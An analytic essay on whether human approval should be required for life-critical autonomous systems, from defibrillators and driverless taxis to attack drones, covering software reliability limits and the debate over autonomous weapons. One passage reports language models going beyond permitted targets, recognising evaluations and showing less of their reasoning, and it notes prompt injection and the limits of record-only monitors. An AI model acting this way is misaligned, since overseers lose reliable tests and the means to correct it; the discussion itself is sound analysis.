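# Whether a human decision-maker is the right line for autonomous systems that lives depend on

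## Life-critical machines and the human in the loop

Computers take many actions on which someone's life depends, often without waiting for a person's permission. One example is the implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD), which surgeons place in patients prone to dangerous heart rhythms. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's patient guide, *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator (ICD)*, the device monitors the heartbeat and delivers a shock when it detects such a rhythm. No doctor approves the shock, and often the patient could not. In ventricular fibrillation, one of the rhythms the device treats, the heart's main chambers quiver without pumping, and the person passes out and can die within minutes, according to Harvard Health Publishing's *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator (ICD)*. The ICD is designed to act without permission, and hardly anyone objects to it.

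People are less willing to accept weapons that fire without human permission. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units with no human intervention, which got the least support in every country. American polls also show support for human control. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 2,200 adults for an advocacy group, found that 73% said military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system kills. Only 29% would ever let AI weapons decide alone to take a life. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, found that 79%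 wanted a human always to make the final decision, with equal percentages among Democrats and Republicans.

The rejection is less firm than those figures suggest. Jungherr and colleagues found unease about fully autonomous lethal force, but no blanket hostility to military AI. Some of the opposition depends on what rivals do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed once respondents believed that another country was working on them.

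People also want a human involved where machines aren't meant to kill, such as in medicine. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters asked Americans who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. 81% wanted both together, 14% the human alone, and 3% the AI alone.

The defibrillator and the drone both read sensors, select an action and carry it out without human approval, with a life at stake. Most people welcome the defibrillator, but many recoil from the drone. Either some difference between the machines justifies the different reactions, or one of the reactions is a mistake.

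### The terms

A life-critical system is one whose failure or wrong action can directly kill or seriously injure someone. Car brakes and defibrillators are both life-critical. A defibrillator can kill by staying idle during a cardiac arrest, and it can also do harm by shocking a heart that was beating normally.

Automation means a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do, whether by fixed rules or by a learned model. For example, attendants once worked the controls in lifts, but now an automatic controller moves the lift after a passenger presses a button. An autonomous system, once switched on, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous in this sense because it chooses its own route around a room after its owner starts it.

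A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that someone wrote and can read. Email spam filters are usually learned models. Engineers train the filter on many messages with the junk labelled as junk, and nobody can point to the line of code that made it reject a particular email.

Autonomy and machine learning are separate properties, though people often group them under the word "AI". A defibrillator can be autonomous while following rules that engineers wrote and doctors adjust. A learned model that marks suspicious spots on a scan but leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist is not autonomous.

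Some writers use "autonomous" more narrowly. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, follows the roboticist Noel Sharkey in separating automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine runs through a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting, like a robot arm painting a car, while an autonomous one works in open, unstructured surroundings. By that definition, a defibrillator is probably only automatic. The broader sense is more useful for comparing medicine with transport and war, because it focuses on the feature in dispute, which is that no person approved the act, and leaves open whether the surroundings matter.

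The "loop" is the cycle in which a machine senses something, selects a response and acts. A person can stand in three relations to it:

- Human in the loop: a person must approve each act before the machine carries it out. A banking app that holds a payment until the customer confirms it works this way.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Cruise control holds a car's speed, and the driver can brake at any moment.
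- Human out of the loop: the machine acts and no person can approve or stop the individual act in time. An airbag inflates before the driver knows that there has been a crash.

A human check is any approval by a person, or any real chance for a person to stop an act, before it takes effect. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding whether a chance is real. Human Rights Watch cites the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A person nominally supervises it, but according to P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, the operator has about half a second to override it. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision is so limited that the person is in effect out of the loop. That seems right, but it leaves the boundary to judgment, and it is even harder to say what counts as a human decision.

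The labels describe people's role in operating a machine, so the same machine can carry different labels. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop.

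A fully autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is close to the American military's definition, which barely changed between 2012 and 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and found that the newer one had dropped the word "human" before "operator". Both versions cover a weapon that "can" select and engage targets, which, read literally, might include the Altius, however cautiously its operators use it.

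### Two jobs for the same person

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the demand for a human in the loop to several traditions that have since merged. In the one from aviation, the person's job is to prevent unintended harm. The autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot monitors the instruments and takes over if something goes wrong. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) gives a similar history, in which "in the loop" was originally an engineering term for a person who could halt a system.

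Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, call this using the human as a safety function. The operator is treated as a component, like a relief valve, and anyone who relies on that component should provide an argument that it will work reliably. They complain that discussions of autonomous systems often skip that argument. They recommend starting a safety analysis with a version of the system that leaves out everything included purely for safety, including an operator who has no other task, and giving people duties only where there is a clear need.

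The second lineage is the weapons debate, where the person's job is to authorise the act. A missile that kills the soldier it was aimed at has worked as intended, and the demand is that a human with the proper authority should choose that death. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that US Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over the lethal use of force. Governments have argued over the same demand at the United Nations for more than a decade. The latest round of talks ended in November with an agreement to hold two more years of discussion, but no commitment to binding rules (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

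Mitchell and colleagues also describe a human-in-the-loop tradition from machine learning, which uses people's corrections and approvals to train models further. This tradition has little bearing on whether a machine may act alone.

In the AI systems that Mitchell and colleagues study, one user now has to both prevent accidents and authorise actions. Combining these jobs is convenient for designers but makes it harder to think clearly about them, because each has a different standard. The standard for preventing accidents is the number of deaths and injuries, so if accidents fell after the operator left the control room, there would be no safety case for keeping the operator. Fewer accidents would not settle whether a person should authorise actions. Suppose engineers build a drone that mistakes civilians for soldiers less often than any human gunner does. Someone who wanted a person there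 only to catch mistakes should now accept the drone firing alone, but its lower error rate is irrelevant to the view that a person must choose each killing.

The jobs also differ in what happens when the person does nothing, for example because they have fallen asleep. The machine carries on if the person is a supervisor with a veto, but it cannot act if it needs the person's authorisation. A person can therefore do the safety job on the loop, but must be in the loop to authorise each act.

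Requiring a human to authorise an attack can be a safety measure, though it is easily mistaken for the moral demand from the weapons debate. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, an article on soldiers working alongside machines, describes a weapon that can destroy targets without human supervision. Military doctrine still requires a person to authorise each target, and the stated reason is to reduce fratricide, the killing of one's own side. A better device for telling friend from foe would weaken that reason.

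Alexander and colleagues point out that armed forces and civil aviation operate on the assumption that in any situation one person is in charge and is by default responsible for whatever happens. Law or politics may therefore keep a human operator in place whether or not the operator makes the system safer.

Arguments go wrong when they confuse the human's job as a safety device with the job of deciding whether to kill. Evidence that operators miss alarms counts against the human as a safety device, but by itself it does not refute the claim that a person must make any decision to kill. That claim is also not enough reason to make a defibrillator wait for a person's approval, since a defibrillator is not there to kill anyone.

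### Eight cases

Eight systems have uses ranging from medicine to nuclear war. They differ in speed, purpose and how much they leave to a person.

| System | What it does | Does a person approve the individual act? |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm | No |
| Reactor shutdown system | Stops the chain reaction when a measurement crosses a set limit | No, though operators can also start a shutdown by hand |
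| Aircraft collision avoidance | Instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close | Usually yes, because the pilot flies the manoeuvre; on some airliners the autopilot does, and the pilot can take over |
| Driverless taxi | Steers, brakes and picks its way through traffic | No |
| AI reading of breast scans | Marks scans that may show cancer | Usually yes: a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back |
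| Ship's close-in defence gun | Detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles | Not in automatic mode, though the crew can stop it |
| Attack drone that picks its own target | Searches for a target and strikes it | No |
| Nuclear launch | Sends nuclear weapons at an enemy | Yes |

The right-hand column has "No" for both the defibrillator and the attack drone, so it doesn't separate life-saving machines from deadly ones. It doesn't separate fixed rules from learned models either. A reactor shutdown system can run on a few simple thresholds with no person involved, while the scan reader is a learned model and a radiologist usually reviews its results.

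The best-known ship's gun is the US Navy's Phalanx, which dates from 1980. Human Rights Watch quotes the Navy's description of it as a weapon that performs the whole sequence by itself, from searching for a target to checking whether the target has been destroyed. The US Department of Defense's 2012 rules allowed weapons of this type, under human supervision, to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but did not allow them to select human beings as targets.

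Autonomous attack drones already exist. According to Just Security, Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, and it can reportedly select and strike targets without an operator. The Israeli Harpy could already find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself in the early 1990s. Activists at the Geneva talks told reporters that such drones have been used in select instances but not on a wide scale, according to ABC News.

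In the nuclear case, different people hold the jobs of catching errors and deciding whether to launch. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air-defence officer, had the task of judging whether warnings of an American attack were sound enough to pass to the country's leaders, who held the authority to launch. When the system reported incoming missiles, he correctly concluded that it had malfunctioned. The Carnegie Council treats him as the model of a human in the loop and notes that he had 30 minutes to decide, but his job was to catch an error in the warnings, not to decide whether to launch.

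All eight cases raise the same three questions. Does distrust of AI imply that computers should not run any life-critical systems, even those that have run on simple rules for decades? Is whatever is wrong with autonomous weapons, such as the attack drone, also wrong with the taxi or the shutdown system? And should the presence of a human decision-maker determine which machines may act?

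## Does distrust of AI mean computers should not run life-critical systems?

Three short steps lead from distrust of AI to a conclusion about machines that have saved lives for decades:

1. Nobody should trust AI with a life-or-death decision unless a person checks it.
2. Computers that run life-critical systems make such decisions with no person checking them.
3. So computers should not run life-critical systems.

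Many people would agree with the opening premise, but hardly any would want the conclusion. Acting on it would mean switching off implanted defibrillators and preventing reactors from shutting down without an operator's permission. A natural response is to infer from the absurd conclusion that at least one premise is false or too broad.

The reverse reading is logically valid, but it shows only that at least one premise is wrong, not that AI is trustworthy. A slightly narrower premise might allow the defibrillator and still rule out many other systems.

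One possible flaw in the argument is the word "AI", because the first premise is about AI and the second is about computers. If AI means learned models, the argument applies to machines such as driverless taxis, but not to a defibrillator or a reactor shutdown system that follows written rules. If AI means any computer that acts by itself, the argument does apply to the defibrillator, but few people believe the first premise, since those who distrust AI are usually thinking of chatbots and not pacemakers.

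The claim that these computers act unchecked is closer to the truth. In five of the eight cases no person approves the individual act, although a ship's crew can stop its gun. (Whether a defibrillator that compares a heartbeat with a threshold makes a "decision" is a separate question.) People check such machines beforehand, when engineers test the software and doctors adjust the settings. These checks are probably why patients accept the defibrillator, though they aren't human checks in the sense used here, since nobody can stop the individual shock. Under the opening premise they could not cure distrust, because only a person's approval of each act could.

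The argument also leaves out what would replace the computer, and its conclusion depends on that. Even an untrustworthy machine may be worth running if doing without it would be worse.

### Four reasons to distrust a machine

People may distrust an AI system for several reasons. It may make too many mistakes, or it may make very few but nobody can show that. An outsider may be able to take it over. It may also pursue aims that nobody gave it.

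These complaints do not apply equally to a pacemaker, a driverless taxi and a frontier language model. A pacemaker is an implant that sends small electrical pulses to keep a slow heart beating steadily. A frontier language model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, like those behind ChatGPT.

| Complaint | Pacemaker | Driverless taxi | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
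| It errs too often | Little reason to think so | Not on the city streets where it has a long record | Depends on the task |
| Nobody can show its error rate | Hard before release, easier once many patients carry it | Shown for injuries, not yet for deaths | Largely true |
| An outsider can take it over | Possible if it has a radio link | Possible, perhaps for a whole fleet | Possible |
| It may pursue aims nobody gave it | No | Little sign of it | Yes |

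The complaint about hacking applies to both old and new technology. If a clinic can adjust a pacemaker by radio, an attacker might be able to as well, though probably for only one patient at a time. The stakes are higher with cars. Thomas (2017), in *Is Society Ready for Driverless cars?*, expected an autonomous car to contain well over 100 million lines of software with many thousands of errors, and worried that criminals or hostile states could seize a fleet. He argued that testing alone can't give high assurance against attack, which requires rigorous analysis and proof. To attack a language model, someone may only need to insert instructions into text that the model reads.

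A newer worry is that an AI system will pursue aims its developers didn't intend. A pacemaker has no aims. A self-driving taxi's models can learn bad driving habits from their training data, but those are ordinary errors that should appear in the crash record. The worry applies to language models. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. Its GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards.

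The company's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, never did so in the same test. But according to Transformer, a publication covering AI, Astra can recognise when it is being evaluated, and the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its own tests much less useful. A pacemaker cannot detect that it is being tested. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by this trend, because reading a model's reasoning is a core part of how the company guards against unintended goals and has no good substitute.

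A person can distrust language models because of their possible aims and have no reason to extend that distrust to a pacemaker. But the complaint that nobody can show the error rate applies to software of every kind, and engineers were making it long before chatbots existed.

### Distrust before AI

In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He had spent years working on software for military aircraft and had no objection to weapons in general. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the shield's software.

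Part of his argument was about software in general. In a traditional analogue machine, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers who test a range of conditions can be fairly confident about what happens between them. They can't assume this with software, because it has an enormous number of possible states, and one wrong instruction can make two nearly identical inputs produce completely different outputs.

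That would condemn all large programs, and Parnas knew that many of them work well enough. He explained that programmers make them work by trial and error. They release software once the rate of new bugs is tolerable, and they keep fixing it while it is in use. He described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

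The missile shield would get none of this. Its designers couldn't know what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, since the enemy could change them on the day of an attack. They couldn't test the shield under realistic conditions. And the war would be over so quickly that people would have little chance to intervene and no chance to fix the program.

One of Parnas's 1985 essays dealt with AI, which then often meant programs built from rules of thumb collected from human experts. Parnas thought the rules were inconsistent and incomplete, and that adding a new one after each failure produced programs whose behaviour people poorly understood. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. People now make a similar complaint about learned models, although engineers build them very differently.

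John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that summer, he accused the critics of speaking "beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the project. McCarthy was right that Parnas had no impossibility theorem. Parnas's remark that the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines described only the state of the art. Parnas's better point was that a proof shows that a program meets its specification, which doesn't help if the specification is wrong about the enemy's decoys.

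This argument is against one system and doesn't apply to most life-critical machines. A pacemaker, for example, has no adversary changing its methods to defeat it, and doctors can check how the device is working and change its settings.

While Parnas was writing, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was injuring patients. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment required a beam current about 100 times greater because a filter absorbed so much of the beam. If the turntable carrying the filter was in the wrong position, the high-current beam could reach the patient unfiltered.

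Earlier models had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to prevent that. AECL dropped many of these from the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had one of the same bugs, but Leveson and Turner point out that its interlocks limited the consequences.

The Therac-25 had a human in the loop. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed P to proceed, which was standard practice. She did so each time it stopped, until it would not resume. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, where a typical treatment is about 200. The operator had approved every burst, relying on a false display. This case doesn't show how well people check computers in general, but it at least casts doubt on the view that a person's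 approval is what makes a computer safe.

In its safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and gave no justification. After the Hamilton overdose, the company blamed a faulty switch, though it admitted that it couldn't be sure of the cause. It claimed that its fix had made the system at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

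Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software, and that there will always be another bug. AECL eventually had to add hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 that worked whatever the software did. The lesson has spread slowly. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) found in *The Therac-25* that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them too.

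### How long a test would take

AECL had no basis for a figure like one in a hundred billion, and even a more careful company would have struggled to justify it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows why. Butler and Finelli worked at NASA, where life-critical systems usually had to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours.

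Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its software fails less than once per billion hours. It runs the software and waits. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs a run so long that software failing once per billion hours would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

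If the failure rate λ is one per billion hours, the required test time T is about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25 software had 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the same rule of thumb, three divided by the failure rate, even 2,700 hours without a failure would support only the claim that the software fails no more than about once per 900 hours.

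Butler and Finelli used a stricter example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years.

They also considered two shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability from 98% per input to less than 0.1%. On the most natural extrapolation, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

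The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same parts of a problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Engineers can detect this when failures are frequent enough to observe, but showing that failures are independent at one in a billion would require the same impossibly long test.

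Butler and Finelli called the result a "terrible bind" because people want computers in life-critical systems but have no feasible way to show by experiment that the computers are reliable enough. Littlewood similarly argued in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

A program may well fail less than once per billion hours even if no one can demonstrate it, so the lack of proof is not evidence that the software is dangerous. Selling the product is also a faster way to accumulate the 342,000 years of operation. If a million patients carried the same pacemaker, they would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. But this tests the software on patients, and the evidence is only as good as the reporting of failures. This approach doesn't work for reactor shutdown systems because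 there are far fewer of them.

Cars are an easier case because human drivers set a much lower bar. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 25 miles per hour that is about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving, some 270 times laxer than one failure per billion hours. They wrote R for the chance of getting through a single mile without a death and C for the desired confidence, and solved for the number of death-free miles:

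n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one person dies during the test, the same formula gives about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, Kalra and Paddock estimate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a car had a lower injury rate than human drivers.

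The choice of 100 cars has annoyed some engineers. According to a message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is true, but Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what a company could prove before selling to the public, and a fleet of 100,000 cars would already be on the public's roads.

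Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a defence of the calculation by Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability. The defence shows that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Driverless cars need regular software updates, and Thomas had warned that new software could invalidate all earlier testing. Read strictly, the assumption would require restarting the count of miles at each update. That seems too harsh when an update changes little, but nobody has a precise rule for how many of the old miles still count.

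### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American metropolitan areas, and it adds millions more each week. Mileage on that scale was out of reach in 2016, when Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

The company compares its taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault, and weights the human figures towards the parts of town where its taxis drive most. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent, with about three where the human rate would have led to 58. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent. The smallest reduction in injury crashes was for rear-end collisions, at 48%, and these make up nearly half of the injury crashes that remain.

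The peer-reviewed version of the comparison appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Suspected serious injuries were down 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Since then, the mileage has nearly quintupled, and the advantage has held up overall and grown for serious injuries.

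Waymo produced these figures about its own product, but they are based on crash reports that federal regulators require, and the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The comparison for serious injuries is probably biased against Waymo, because many human crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo adjusts the human figures for this when it counts injuries of any kind but not when it counts serious ones.

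The record does not yet show that the taxis kill fewer people. Waymo itself says that it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, and its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. It must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles soon after June, but that number applies only if no one has died in a crash involving its cars, whoever caused it. At the average American rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so a fleet no safer than average would have one or none about a fifth of the time by chance. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis because it includes motorways and motorcyclists.

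There is good indirect evidence that driving systems can reduce deaths. Serious injuries and deaths have many of the same causes, and some of these, such as drunk driving and phone use, don't apply to a driving system. In a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A system that prevented 95% of serious crashes would very likely reduce deaths too, though it might not if it had a rare kind of failure that tends to be fatal.

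The results are also limited to certain places. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The comparison also pools many versions of the software, so the earlier problem with updates applies here too. The taxis can request help from a remote human in confusing situations, but the company describes this as giving the car information, and nobody approves each turn.

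The taxi is the most useful of the eight cases for assessing the argument from distrust. It relies on learned models and acts without a person's approval in situations where it can kill, so the opening premise applies to it under the narrow meaning of "AI". The premise seems wrong about the taxi, though the record is limited.

### Reliability as a reason to refuse

The same reasoning has come up in a dispute over weapons. In early 2026 the US Department of War was insisting that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

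The two refusals rest on different grounds. Amodei called mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a more accurate surveillance system would make that objection stronger. His objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power them, and that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. A more accurate system would weaken this objection. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable, which suggests it did not consider the weapons wrong in themselves.

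So the refusal has a date on it. If somebody shows that the systems are reliable enough, the main reason for it is gone.

Amodei complicates this by adding that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist today. "Judgment" could mean a skill, such as telling a soldier who is surrendering from one who is reaching for a weapon. A machine might one day match people at that, so on this reading the objection is still about reliability. Or it could mean that a human has to make the judgment, in which case no test result would be enough. The first reading fits his wording better, because he is describing what a weapon can be relied on to do, and he suggests that oversight could make up for what is missing. But he defines these weapons as taking humans out of the loop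 entirely, so the oversight can't consist of someone approving each strike. He doesn't say what it would involve, but presumably it would include testing and limits on where and when a commander may use the weapon.

The statement also concerns only frontier AI models. It does not apply to defibrillators or to the Phalanx, which was shooting at missiles long before such models existed.

An objection of principle, such as the view that a person must choose each killing, would apply even to a perfectly reliable system, so it needs its own defence. People who hold that view now agree with Amodei on what to do, but they would disagree with him if tests showed that the systems were reliable enough.

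That result may take a long time. Strigini's condition, that the system and its surroundings stay the same, is roughly true of city traffic. Thomas expected pedestrians to bully driverless cars by stepping out in front of them, but most road users aren't trying to make the taxi crash. An enemy is trying to make the weapon fail and will change tactics as soon as something works, as Parnas said about decoys in 1985. A weapon's good record in the last war is therefore weaker evidence of future reliability than a taxi's good record last month. Someone who objects only on grounds of reliability could keep objecting for years without being inconsistent.

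### Compared with what?

The argument from distrust holds that computers fall short of a standard of trustworthiness, but it doesn't compare them with the alternative. When the alternative is a person, the record isn't impressive. Kalra and Paddock cite about 32,000 road deaths a year in the United States, with human error behind more than 90% of crashes. Alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes and distraction in 10%. Requiring proof of safety before trusting a driver would also rule out most human drivers.

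A better premise would be that a computer should run a life-critical system by itself only where good evidence shows it does better than whatever would replace it. The defibrillator easily meets this standard because no person can deliver a shock in time. The taxi meets it for injuries in the cities where it has a record. By Amodei's account, a weapon run by a frontier model would not meet it today.

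The comparison also suggests that waiting can do harm. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people, and holding them back until they are much safer. Earlier release prevented more harm in the model. But a company that follows this advice has to know that its cars are slightly safer, which is hard to establish in advance because a small advantage takes far more miles to detect than a large one.

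It also matters which people the machine is compared with. Waymo's benchmark is the average driver, which includes people who are drunk or half asleep. A sober and careful driver could reasonably want a higher standard. The company also compares its system in simulation with an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but it can't turn this comparison into a crash rate because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover. Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison than the average driver. In a study covering 25 million miles, Waymo's taxis had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in recent car models, which crash less than older ones.

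Sometimes the relevant alternative to a computer-controlled machine is another machine, not a person. Nobody proposed treating the Therac-25's patients by hand. The alternative was a machine like the Therac-20, which had a version of the same bug but also had interlocks that prevented it from hurting anyone. The Therac-25 might have looked acceptable compared with no treatment, but it was indefensible compared with a machine its own manufacturer had already built.

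Average crash rates don't capture the risk that a faulty update or a successful attack could affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas a tired driver crashes only one. A good safety record gives little assurance against an event that hasn't happened yet, so it makes sense to release updates gradually and to make sure that a car can reach a safe state, such as stopping at the roadside, when something goes wrong. Putting a driver back behind every wheel might also help during a fleet-wide failure, but it would bring back drunk and distracted driving the rest of the time.

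## What counts as a human decision

Anyone who demands that a human decide has to specify which decision they mean. Nobody approves an implanted defibrillator's individual shocks, but engineers and doctors decide beforehand when it should deliver one. If such choices count as human decisions, all eight cases involve one, including the attack drone that picks its own target. If only approval of the individual act counts, five of the eight involve none.

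### Where people decide

People can influence what a machine does at six points: when they design it, set its thresholds, switch it on, limit where and for how long it can act, approve an individual act, or stop one. For the defibrillator and the Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, the decisions look like this:

| Point of decision | Implanted defibrillator | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
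| Design | Engineers write the rules for telling a dangerous rhythm from a fast but harmless one | Engineers write the rules for telling an incoming missile from other objects |
| Thresholds | A doctor sets the heart rate that triggers treatment and how long it must last | Engineers and crew set criteria such as speed and heading |
| Switching on | The medical team activates it, with the patient's consent | A commander authorises its use, and an operator selects automatic mode |
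| Place and time | It can shock one heart, until the battery runs down or a doctor turns it off | It can hit only what comes close to the ship, until the operator leaves automatic mode |
| Approving the act | Nobody | Nobody |
| Stopping the act | A clinician can suspend shocks by holding a magnet over the device | The operator can halt firing |

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) reports that an operator normally controls the gun directly, and switches it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. Horowitz's former office in the Pentagon rewrote the American policy on such weapons. The chance to stop either machine from acting may be of little use, because a patient who collapses alone can't use a magnet and a missile may be seconds from the ship.

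The doctor also decides much earlier than the operator. A patient may carry a defibrillator for years before its first shock, whereas the gun's operator turns on automatic mode during an attack or shortly before one. If the time between decision and act mattered most, the gun would be under tighter human control than the defibrillator.

The defibrillator only carries out a decision the doctor has already made. The doctor chose a condition, such as a heart rate above a limit for a certain time, and the device detects when the condition holds. This is a good description of a machine with fixed rules, but it fits a learned model less well. Someone who sends out a drone trained to recognise soldiers has also chosen a condition, but nobody can write down what the model responds to. The person has decided to rely on the model without knowing exactly what will trigger an attack, which might be a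 uniform, a posture, or something the model's developers never noticed.

Often the human decision belongs to several people. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that it takes three to six people to hit a target with one small piloted drone in Ukraine. They include a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to attack. CSIS also expects the choice of target to move into software that combines sensor data and assigns drones to targets. A pilot could then fly the drone entirely by hand towards a target that a computer had picked, so it isn't enough to ask how autonomous the drone is.

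In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "anchor" to mean a point where outside information or human standards enter an automated system. They argue that an anchor can move from the moment of operation back to the design stage, or from an operator to an institution's procedures. In their view, machines can do routine checking, but people still have to authorise the system's purpose and any change to it.

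Their work also shows why a last-minute check can be useless. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system did what its owner wanted in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give both runs the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. An officer who approves strikes using only the drone's video has a similar problem. If a farmer with a spade and a soldier with a rifle look the same on the screen, the officer can't tell them apart either. Approval helps only if the officer knows something the drone doesn't, or is better at interpreting the same pictures.

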